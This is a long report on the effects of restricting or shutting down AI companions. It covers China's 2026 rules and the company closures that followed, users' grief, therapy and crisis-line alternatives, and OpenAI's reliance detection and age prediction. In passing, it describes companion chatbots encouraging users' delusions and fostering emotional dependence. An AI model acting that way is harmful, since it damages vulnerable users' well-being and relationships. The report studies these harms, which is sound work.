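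In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Gahui Kim and colleagues tested warnings more directly by ending people's interactions with an immersive AI either suddenly or after a warning. Do and colleagues report that the warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. This suggests that notice most helps the people who feel the loss most. But people who are attached to an AI aren't necessarily isolated, and losing an AI in an experiment is milder than losing one that has been part of someone's life for years.

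Do and colleagues did not find that poor communication made the initial reaction worse, but signs of depression increased by about 1.4% a day after poorly communicated events, relative to other events. That estimate is uncertain. Even with a week's warning, many Soulmate users experienced the app's shutdown as a death.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no platform had deliberately designed for the end of users' relationships with their companions. They recommend advance notice, readable copies of conversations and "sunset modes" that phase a companion out gradually. A gradual ending might help someone find other support before the companion goes, but it would also keep a user in a harmful relationship for longer, which would be dangerous if the chatbot is encouraging the user's delusions.

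### The cost of losing a bond and the effect of living without it

A restriction can cause harm at first, such as grief, but still benefit people in the long run by leaving them with less of the AI, or none. Someone may likewise be miserable after leaving a bad partner but better off a year later.

An invented example shows why the length of a study matters. Suppose that losing a companion lowers a user's well-being by 3 points on a ten-point scale, and that this drop fades evenly over six weeks. The total loss equals being 1 point worse off for nine weeks. If the user is then 0.2 points better off than before, making up for that loss takes 45 weeks, but if the user is 0.2 points worse off, it never happens. A study that ended after two weeks would find almost the same drop in well-being in both cases.

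Do and colleagues followed each event for 14 days, so they mostly measured the one-time harm. Some of it seems to pass quickly. The extra loneliness after events without transition support shrank by about 3.8% a day, and at that rate would disappear in roughly ten days. They found no comparable decline in suicidal expression, though the study may have been too small to detect one.

Distress on a forum can decline even if its users have not recovered. People who have lost a companion may leave the forum because they feel better, because they have moved to another app, or because they no longer want to talk about it. The last group is especially worrying if they have few friends, since there may be nobody else to notice how they are doing.

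The available evidence doesn't show how permanently losing a companion affects people. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness, but most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and could return to it afterwards. Replika's users got their old companions back after seven weeks, and GPT-4o's paying users got theirs back within days. Researchers could study permanent loss after Soulmate's closure and GPT-4o's final retirement, but they would have to find the same users a year later and ask how they were, how many friends they had, and what they were using instead.

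Knox and colleagues treat the fact that a companion can be discontinued as a harmful trait in itself, because users can become attached to something the company may withdraw at any time. On this view, part of the one-time harm of losing a companion comes from the decision to sell it without planning for its end. That doesn't reduce the user's loss, but it does affect who should pay for transition support.

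Applying a restriction only to new users avoids most of the one-time harm, because they have no bond to lose. Replika ended up with something like this when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February 2023. But this approach leaves existing users unprotected, including any whom the companion is harming. A developer could offer them a choice with a deadline and help with the change, but someone who depends heavily on a companion may be the least willing to give it up, whether or not they would be better off without it.

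## What followed when China restricted emotional dependence on AI?

The disruptions described so far mostly affected one company's users at a time, but in China, four companies withdrew AI companions within about two weeks in the summer of 2026, as national rules on such products took effect. The rules did not ban AI companions for adults, so the companies went further than required.

### What the rules require

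The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains all 32 articles.

The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. Customer service, factual questions, help with work, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Coverage depends on how a chatbot behaves rather than how its maker sells it, so the rules can apply to one feature of a general assistant and not the rest.

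Providers may not pander to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Both provisions restrict companies, and adults remain free to become attached to a chatbot. If the first provision requires both dependence or addiction and damage to real relationships, it might not cover isolated users, who have few relationships to damage.

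The provider must remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules does not. If a user does seem dependent, the provider must also show a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. Users can continue after either message, whereas China's limits on video gaming stop minors from playing.

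The rules are much stricter for minors. No one under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must try to identify minors and move them to a special mode where guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. Providers must also give users a way to appeal if they are wrongly classed as minors.

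Providers must give older people guidance on healthy use, show them clear warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. The measures also encourage companies to expand companionship for older people and support for "particular groups", so the government evidently sees some benefit in emotionally supportive AI.

### How the draft changed

The regulator had published a draft in December 2025, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that its impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower in scope but stricter in several other ways:

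| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like services that interact emotionally with people | Only continuing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up telling the user to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other services under 14 |
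| Older people | No simulations of their relatives or other people close to them | No such ban |
| Explicit suicidal crisis | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, by a method it chooses |
| Guardian or emergency contact | Required for minors and older people | Required for all users |
| Chat histories | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

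Some of these changes could matter most to people with little other support. A widow may now legally talk to a simulation of her late husband. The draft would have prevented this if she counted as an older user. But a suicidal user who has nobody to call may no longer be able to reach a human through the app. Both versions require providers to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. Someone without close friends or family may have no one to name, and the measures include no exception for them.

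### The government's reasons

*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists the stated aims of China's measures as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. China Daily reports that the measures strengthen protection for users, especially minors and older people. According to Latham & Watkins, the authorities were responding to emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

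*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes the AI governance expert Yolanda Ma, who describes a Chinese tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems. Ma also mentions suicides by young Americans who had used AI companions.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, has defended the rules, arguing that emotional investment in AI easily leads to dependence and weakens people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). This is plausible, but the studies of companion users discussed earlier did not measure whether anyone's social skills declined. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) also defends the rules,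 citing users' emotional dependence.

Many Chinese people suspect that the government also wants women to have more children, according to the Associated Press. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the agency that the authorities ban any app that keeps women too absorbed to give birth. The 32 articles do not mention marriage or births. Adults may still have virtual partners, which would be strange if the main purpose were to push women towards marriage. Officials may have had unstated reasons, but the only evidence for this one is suspicion.

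### What the companies did

Tencent removed user-created chatbots, known in China as agents, from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut them down on Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). NetEase Cloud Music closed its companion app Miaoshi on 14 July.

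Doubao's users therefore had about 11 days' notice, and could then view and save their old conversations until 15 October. TechNode describes a viewing period for both Doubao and Qwen, but The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen's users lost their histories at shutdown, and that Qwen's human-like agents stopped working on 10 July. If so, some people had less than a week to save two years of messages.

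Article 16 requires providers to let users copy their chat histories, contrary to The Next Web's further claim that the measures give users no right to take their data with them. But Article 16 does not require a format that another app can read, and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba offered to transfer a companion's accumulated memory. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could build a new character.

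The companies had alternatives to closure. Maoxiang stayed open, adding two-hour reminders and blocking some interactions for minors. Xingye, a companion app from the AI developer MiniMax, also stayed open, but its mode for minors had fewer characters and was unavailable between 10 pm and 6 am.

*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies blamed uncertainty about the rules. The government had not yet published detailed standards, so developers did not know what would count as compliance. The fines are trivial for companies of this size, but regulators can also order a service to stop. Doubao has 382 million monthly users, so ByteDance may have thought it safer to drop one feature than to risk trouble for the whole app. Analysts told Yicai, which published the article, that other companies might also move such features into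 separate apps.

Some users argued that ByteDance had ended free companions to sell users another product, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Maoxiang does offer a subscription, at 25 yuan a month. But Yuan and colleagues caution that users' theories don't establish the company's motives, and that the timing alone doesn't prove the rules caused any particular closure.

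### How many people lost a companion?

There is no reliable figure for how many people were affected. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026), which republished the Associated Press story, refers to "millions of Chinese" in its headline, but ABC News's version of the story doesn't include that number. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has published a figure.

The closest evidence is from 2024, when Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million agents. Some people had made several agents, and others had probably forgotten the one they made. Doubao's user base has since grown almost fifteenfold, but many of the new users may only want search or homework help. Maoxiang had only about 3.9 million monthly users in June 2026. An estimate of "millions" is therefore possible, but it is a guess.

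### What users told reporters

Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend without getting to say goodbye. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, also surnamed Li, described talking to a video game character for more than five hours a day. She credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Li is a common surname, but the two accounts are similar enough that they may come from the same person.

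A woman surnamed Chen gave Sixth Tone a critical account of her AI companion, which she had modelled on a former boyfriend. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages in under a year. Chen became addicted, and the companion made her cling to the past.

Chen seems to be the kind of user the government wanted to protect, but closing one service while others remained open did not end her dependence. She moved her data to Maoxiang, paid for another copy of her former boyfriend on a different platform, and said she would gladly pay to have the original back. Her loss was only weeks old, and she may feel differently in a year.

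Song's experience was milder. When she moved to Chengdu for her first job, she knew nobody her own age, and she used AI for patient conversation. By the time of the shutdown, she was not especially attached to it. The need for a companion can be real but temporary, and a shutdown during her first months in the city might have hurt her much more.

### Who is missing from these accounts

The users that reporters named or described were mostly women in their teens or twenties, several of them students. Song, a designer, was new to a city but not typical of the many migrants who leave the countryside for factory or service work. None of these stories features an older user or someone living in a village. Such people may also have been affected, but reporters may find it easier to reach young women who post about their loss online.

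These interviews also don't include people who felt relieved or who started seeing friends more. News outlets have little reason to cover someone who was fine after their chatbot closed. Like the accounts from Soulmate's users, the interviews can't show how common grief was.

The study by Yuan and colleagues draws on many more people but has a similar limitation. They say it is, as far as they know, the first empirical study of how companion users responded to a national change in regulation. They analysed 89 posts, 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies published on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, between 10 April and 10 August. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban. Their search terms included phrases about reviving agents and opposing their removal, but none about relief, so the search was more likely to find people who resisted the change.

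Many of these people tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Some succeeded, and one reported that conversation still flowed naturally and that the companion knew details from their earlier chats. For others, the rebuilt companion felt like a stranger with the same name, and one person felt they had lost their lover a second time.

Skill and equipment affected what people could try. Users shared export tools and instructions, and some sorted through strangers' chat histories for them. But when someone suggested rebuilding a companion on a home computer, another user replied that they didn't have a computer. The reply is rare evidence that a lack of resources can make a restriction harder to escape, though one comment can't show how often that happened.

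Some users argued that people turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, and that removing it leaves them with even less. These users described the needs of isolated or underserved people, but the researchers generally could not verify the users' identities, wellbeing or length of companion use. Some users were willing to accept limits. One said that verification or reasonable charges would have been acceptable if established relationships could continue, although charges would have excluded users who could not afford them.

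At least one person wrote that they had said goodbye and would rely on themselves from then on, but commenters urged them to keep campaigning. Others may be reluctant to admit on such a forum that they have moved on. Of the 34 posts selected from after the shutdown, 14 had disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussion, so the study is weakest on how people adapted.

A separate survey covered 612 users of companion apps in mainland China. The Next Web reports that people who used the apps more often were more attached to them, and that attachment was associated with less loneliness and greater well-being. Participants were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show whether the apps helped them or how they would fare without them.

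### Whom the rules treat as vulnerable

China's measures give special protection according to age, which misses a depressed or friendless 35-year-old. Dong and Wang (2026), in the Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise this as too simple a way to identify vulnerable people and propose adding mental state. The draft measures partly did this by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. The final version dropped that general duty, although providers must still respond when they notice extreme emotions or signs of dependence. Assessing everyone's mental state might direct help to those who need it, but it would require companies to examine very private conversations more closely.

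Better identification would not settle what to offer the people identified. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also find ways to support people who seek social comfort. The measures require providers to announce that a companion service is ending, but not to help its users find other support.

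## What do people turn to when AI support is withdrawn?

Someone who loses an AI companion might see a therapist, call a crisis line, download a mental health app, talk to friends, find another chatbot or do without. The substitutes meet different needs. Therapy can treat depression but provides little company at an hour a week, which another chatbot may offer without any treatment. Researchers have rarely followed people from a restricted chatbot to whatever they used next, so most of the evidence concerns the options available to them rather than their choices.

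### Therapy

In the United States, price is often the first obstacle to seeing a therapist. Zhu, Huntington and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US*, collected the listings of 175,083 private therapists from a large online directory in late 2023. About 35% took no insurance, and the average price for patients who paid for themselves was $143 a session. *Annual state of private practice report (2025 in review)* (2026), by SimplePractice, which sells software to therapists, gives a similar average of $139.75 for 2025. Privately insured adults who saw an in-network therapist averaged about nine visits in 2017. At the 2025 price, that many visits would cost someone paying without insurance about $1,300.

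Insurance helps only if a therapist accepts it. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, paid an average of $83 a session, and $39 in Pennsylvania. A therapist with a full diary earns less from a Medicaid patient than from one who pays cash. Zhu and colleagues could not tell which kinds of insurance each therapist accepted, but *Using Demand Analysis to Examine Private Practice Mental Health Providers’ Decision* reports that fewer private therapists accept Medicaid than accept insurance in general. The directory also leaves out therapists employed by community clinics, which treat many poor patients, so it understates these patients' access to care.

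Some poor families still pay for their children's mental health care themselves. *Self-Pay Outpatient Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents, by Socioeconomic Status* reports that families earning under $28,000 a year paid a median of $95 for each child's visit that they covered themselves. That is more than a sixth of a week's income even for a family earning close to $28,000.

Americans who can pay may not have to wait long. About 60% of independent clinicians told SimplePractice that they had an opening within seven days, and the share was slightly higher in rural areas. At the end of 2025, 137 million people lived in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals, and those areas had only 27% of the provision they needed, according to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*. These shortages mostly reflect the number of psychiatrists.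 Becker's Behavioral Health explains that an area generally qualifies when it has at least 30,000 residents per psychiatrist, or 20,000 where need is unusually high. A county may therefore have a counsellor with openings but no psychiatrist to prescribe medication. An uninsured person in Chicago can be underserved because they can't afford care, and an insured person with bipolar disorder in rural Montana because there is no psychiatrist nearby.

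In England, adults can refer themselves for free talking therapy on the National Health Service (NHS). The average wait for a first appointment was 21.5 days in 2024/25, according to *Mental Health Services*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2026). NHS Digital reports that 85% of those who finished treatment in June 2026 had waited less than six weeks to start.

The first figure covers only people who attended an appointment, which is often an assessment rather than treatment. The second covers only the 58,029 referrals that ended with a finished course of treatment, out of 160,175 that ended that month. Some of the people left out may have given up waiting, though others probably felt better or needed a different service.

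Children wait much longer. Among those still waiting for a first contact with English mental health services, the median wait was 328 days in the three months to April 2026, up from 280 a year earlier, according to The NHS Alliance. A typical child may be seen sooner than this median suggests, because children who wait longer are more likely to be in the queue when it is counted. NHS Providers counted 377,970 children and young people in this queue in October 2025. An age limit on AI companions therefore affects the people who wait longest for the free alternative.

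Families with money can avoid the NHS queue. Of the counsellors surveyed by the professional body NCPS (2026), 70.9% had seen clients who went private because of NHS delays. TherapyRoute's *How Much Does Therapy Cost in the UK in 2026?* reports that more than half of the listings in one British directory advertise sessions at £40 to £60. Psychologists charge more, with an average price of £129 in 2025, up from £96 in 2022, according to a survey of 349 of them described in DJS Research's *Private psychologist prices have increased by more than a third since 2022*.

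Cheaper therapy would help underserved users more than isolated ones. NHS patients have 8.5 therapy sessions on average before treatment ends. A good therapist may help someone make friends, but a person who used to talk to an AI companion every evening will still have most evenings to fill.

### Crisis lines

A crisis line is free, needs no referral and is available at night, so it is the closest human equivalent to a chatbot for someone in acute distress. The main American line, 988, is open to everyone. Until July 2025, young LGBTQ people could also press 3 to reach specially trained counsellors.

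Monthly contacts to the 988 Lifeline's service for LGBTQ+ young people grew from about 2,000 in September 2022 to nearly 70,000, according to NPR's *Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people* (2025). The government ended the service on 17 July 2025. SAMHSA (2025), the agency in charge of 988, said that the service had spent its $33 million and that 988 would focus on "serving all help seekers". KFF Health News' *The National Suicide Hotline For LGBTQ+ Youth Shut Down* describes states rushing to replace the lost support.

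Congress then directed $33.1 million towards restoring specialised services, as a letter from the federal health department confirms. *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (The Advocate, 2026) reports that the LGBTQ+ youth option returned on 30 September 2026, after more than 14 months. It returned without the Trevor Project, the charity that had handled most of the contacts. *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch this year* (Shastri, 2026) had warned that it might. According to The Advocate, officials have also said that the service must follow an executive order denying federal recognition of transgender identities, so it is unclear what help transgender callers can expect.

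Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats during this gap. For the next ten months, an LGBTQ teenager who had lost an AI companion could call 988 but could not ask for a counsellor trained to help LGBTQ young people. LGBTQ young people are more than four times as likely as their peers to attempt suicide, according to *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support* (Gebbia, 2026). There is no count of teenagers who lost both kinds of support, but the overlap shows that an alternative can disappear for reasons unrelated to AI, so a developer that checks what help exists before imposing a limit may need to check again later.

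Most people who use AI companions are not in crisis. Crisis counsellors can help in an emergency, but they can't chat every evening with someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### Purpose-built mental health tools

People who lose a general chatbot could turn to one designed for mental health, but these can close too. Woebot, which launched in 2017, led people through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June and let users download their conversations until then.

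*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. She also said that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). A company that wants approval to treat an illness has to pay for evidence that its product works. The maker of a general assistant can avoid that expense by making no medical claims, even if people use the assistant for the same purpose. Strict rules for treatment tools can therefore push people towards chatbots that were not designed or tested as treatment.

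Yara AI, a therapy app launched in 2024, closed for the opposite reason. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood decided that AI was "not just inadequate" but dangerous for people in crisis or with deep trauma, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). This was a founder's judgement rather than a research finding, but it went against his business interests. If he was right, a purpose-built chatbot may be a reasonable replacement for someone with mild anxiety but a bad one for someone who is suicidal.

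Some public alternatives remain. Wales offers free online therapy with no referral and no waiting list, according to TherapyRoute. In England, NHS Digital recorded 15,610 sessions of internet-enabled therapy in May 2026, about one for every six people who entered talking therapy that month. People can use such programmes without paying or travelling, but they still need a device, a connection and somewhere private. Where lawmakers ban AI therapy outright, people will have fewer tools of this kind.

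### Friends and family

Supporters of a restriction might hope that people will spend the freed time with each other. Some of the ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks did turn to relatives and colleagues. This is free, and poor or uninsured people may be able to do it as easily as anyone else.

Isolated users may have no one to turn to when a chatbot is withdrawn. They would first have to make a friend, which takes far longer than the notice companies usually give. A befriending scheme or an introduction to a local group might help them more than a file of their old conversations, but no one has tested this with people who have just lost an AI companion.

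Even someone with close friends may not be able to talk to them about everything. A gay teenager might have loving parents who would react badly to learning that their child is gay, and a woman whose husband frightens her might have little chance to speak to anyone privately. Many young people keep their conversations with chatbots secret, and some may have good reason to think that telling someone would make things worse.

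### Other AI products

Switching to another chatbot is usually easier than finding a therapist or a friend. In a search of Google Play, Do and colleagues found 152 AI apps that people could use for companionship. A limit on one app, or on only the largest companies, leaves many other apps available.

Some users moved to other apps after Soulmate and the Chinese services closed, though it is unclear what share did. Some of these apps may have weaker safeguards, particularly if people choose them because they have fewer limits. Other people run openly available models on their own computers, which prevents a company from withdrawing the companion but also from sending break reminders or responding to suicidal messages.

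Money and technical skill make these moves easier. Rebuilding a companion means saving old conversations and getting another system to use them, and running a capable model at home takes a fairly powerful computer. The RedNote user who had no computer could not try this. Attachment also matters, since a casual user has little reason to go to such trouble.

The people most likely to lose access under a restriction are therefore those who don't care enough to get around it and those who care a great deal but lack the means. Whether the second group is worse off depends on whether the AI was helping or harming them. If a companion was feeding a man's delusions, being too poor to rebuild it might protect him, while a richer man could move to an app with no safeguards. If the companion was helping him, he loses support that a richer man could pay to replace.

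### Age and identity checks

A service that bars teenagers has to work out which of its users are adults. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that age limits therefore threaten adults' privacy too, because some age checks require people to disclose their real identities.

Showing a driving licence is a small nuisance for most adults, but someone with no current licence or passport may be unable to pass an age check at all. People who are poor, homeless or newly arrived in a country are more likely to be in this position. A service can estimate age from a photograph, but it may misjudge adults who look young, and some people have no working camera. A right to appeal is of limited use if the appeal requires a document the person lacks.

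Other people have the documents but are afraid to use them. An immigrant without legal status, or a nurse who worries that an employer will learn about her depression, may give up the chatbot rather than attach their name to what they tell it. The fear is reasonable even if the company is honest now, since the sale of Character.ai would pass adults' conversations to a new owner. A developer can reduce the risk by having a separate company check the document and report only that the user is old enough, but the users with the most to fear may be the hardest to convince that this is what happens.

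Requiring parental consent creates a similar problem for teenagers. The CHAT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would bar young people from AI companions unless a parent or guardian registered the account. A teenager who uses a companion to talk about being gay, or about violence at home, might not dare ask. ITIF, a think tank, recommends better parental controls instead of bans, but controls that let parents see a child's conversations could expose the same secrets. It offers no estimate of how many people such measures would deter.

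### Limits on gaming and social media

China's limits on video games offer some evidence about whether people obey this kind of rule. From November 2019, under-18s could play for only 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues compared billions of hours of play from before and after the change, and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common.

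The records did not identify players' ages, so adults' playing time could have hidden a fall in play among minors. They also covered only one part of the industry and predated the much stricter limits of 2021. The study gives good reason to doubt that a time limit works just because a government has announced one, but it can't show whether poor or isolated children were more likely to obey.

Avoiding a limit on companions may also be harder than avoiding a limit on games. A boy who borrows his grandfather's account can play much the same game, but an AI companion on that account won't have his past conversations. The gaming study may therefore understate how much a limit on companions would change, at least for users attached to a particular companion.

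Australia's social media limit resembles Character.AI's ban on teenagers more closely. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law penalises companies rather than children or parents, and platforms may not accept only government documents as proof of age. Lawmakers could copy this rule for chatbots, since it protects people without documents better than simply requiring identification.

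The Australian limit is a less reliable guide to what teenagers lose. Social media can help a gay teenager in a remote town find other people like them, so researchers would need to study isolated, rural and LGBTQ teenagers separately, ideally with surveys from before the limit began. Even a clear result would not apply directly to AI companions. The law doesn't cover messaging services, so teenagers can keep in touch with friends they met on Instagram, though they may find it harder to make new ones. A teenager barred from a companion app doesn't lose a human friend, but can't continue the conversation elsewhere.

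## How do developers decide whom to restrict?

A developer can apply a limit to every user, to a group such as teenagers, or only to people whose conversations suggest they are at risk. OpenAI does all three in ChatGPT and has published much about how. Other companies have used simpler rules, such as Character.AI's ban on under-18s and Replika's exemption for existing users.

### Measuring emotional reliance

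OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond differently to users who seem too attached to it. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from concerning patterns, such as signs that someone may be attached exclusively to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. By this description, affection or long conversations alone would not count as concerning.

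Isolated users are harder to judge. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night and never mentions a friend may have dropped their friends or may never have had any. The chat logs could look much the same either way, but a push to call a friend might help in the first case, while in the second there is nobody to call.

The post estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened attachment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the problem sound much bigger, calling emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people (Euronews, 2026). Both could be right if young users are far more attached than older ones, or if Altman meant something milder. The post doesn't break its figures down by age, loneliness or anything else, so it doesn't show whether either explanation is correct.

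When a user says they prefer talking to AI, OpenAI wants the model to reply warmly, say that it is meant to add to what they get from other people rather than replace it, and ask what makes these conversations easier. This is a mild restriction, since the user can keep talking. But the reply assumes that the user gets something from other people. Someone with no friends may find it useless or hurtful, although the question gives them a chance to explain.

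OpenAI reports that answers breaking the rules on emotional reliance fell by about 80% in real conversations between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. It also reports that the share of acceptable answers on an automated test of difficult conversations rose from 51% to 98%. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers.

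All these figures measure the model's answers, not whether users became less lonely or saw more of their friends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a cooler chatbot rather than a warmer one for a month changed people's attachment but not their emotional or social health. Better answers by OpenAI's standard may therefore not make people much better off.

The clinicians also disagreed about what a good answer was, reaching the same conclusion only 71% to 77% of the time. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, from a pool who had practised in 60 countries. This gives OpenAI a range of professional opinion, but it doesn't replace asking isolated users what helped them.

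### Where reliance becomes a problem

Researchers have not found an obvious point at which attachment becomes harmful. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found a wide spectrum of involvement with robots and chatbots. The studies showed meaningful bonds but did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold, and their choice can greatly change how many people they restrict.

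In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to define excessive reliance by its kind rather than its amount. They treat reliance as excessive when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy, for example by leading them to hand important decisions to the AI. They record harm separately so they can check whether worrying behaviour and harm occur together.

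The researchers examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, after excluding transcripts that consisted only of role-play. At least one behaviour linked to excessive reliance appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%), so at least 60 of those 72 showed no observable harm. A rule that restricted anyone who showed a single sign of overreliance would therefore mostly restrict people who had come to no harm that the researchers could see.

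A transcript can miss harm that happens elsewhere, such as a user cancelling dinner with a friend. Many of these histories were also short, with a median of 47 turns per user. Still, the gap between 63.2% and OpenAI's 0.15% partly reflects the difference between companion apps and a general assistant, but it also illustrates how much the threshold matters. Nguyen and colleagues counted any single behaviour, while OpenAI looked for heightened attachment.

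Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring patterns, with stronger measures as the signs accumulate. They found that the significance of a behaviour depended partly on its context, including whether the person had lost access to other support. This is a reason to treat isolated users differently, but it doesn't show how, because having no one else could make it both more dangerous to rely on an AI and more harmful to lose it.

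### Rerouting and safety notes

Rerouting sends sensitive messages to a different model one message at a time, so it can affect someone having one bad evening as well as someone in a long crisis. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to use warning signs from earlier conversations. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about past signs of serious danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

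The notes can help ChatGPT recognise danger that no single message reveals. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they are usually but not always right. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe a way for users to read or correct them.

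OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. The check is useful, but an overall result could hide a loss to a small group. A novelist who writes about suicide, or a person who recovered months ago and wants to talk about something else, might find the added caution tiresome.

### Restricting people by predicted age

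The restrictions are stricter for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* adds that the model should not call itself a friend. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that teenagers also get more frequent break reminders.

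OpenAI chose these limits partly by reasoning about what might cause attachment. Allison Mishkin, its head of child development, told Euronews that the company had identified "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some support for this reasoning in adults, but a rule based on plausible cues still needs to be tested on teenagers, including those with few friends.

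Common Sense Media found that teenagers can still turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm in its settings. This might preserve some comfort for a lonely teenager without the pretence of a relationship, or it might undo part of the protection. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, also reports that some safeguards failed to work as promised in Common Sense Media's tests.

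OpenAI's stated principles put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and call for encouraging offline relationships. In the launch announcement, OpenAI quotes a Miami mathematics teacher who says that not every student has someone at home to help with homework. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a way to fill that gap, but the announcement makes no similar argument for teenagers who have nobody at home to talk to about their feelings.

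To apply these rules, OpenAI has to work out who is a teenager. According to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's age-prediction system may consider the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long the account has existed. The system can place an account in the teenage version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. When it can't tell how old a user is, it assumes they are under 18, according to Android Authority.

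Age prediction protects teenagers who lie about their age, but it also restricts some adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate, overall or for particular groups. The system could plausibly mistake a mature student who asks about coursework every afternoon, or an adult with a learning disability, for a teenager, but testing would be needed to show whether this happens often.

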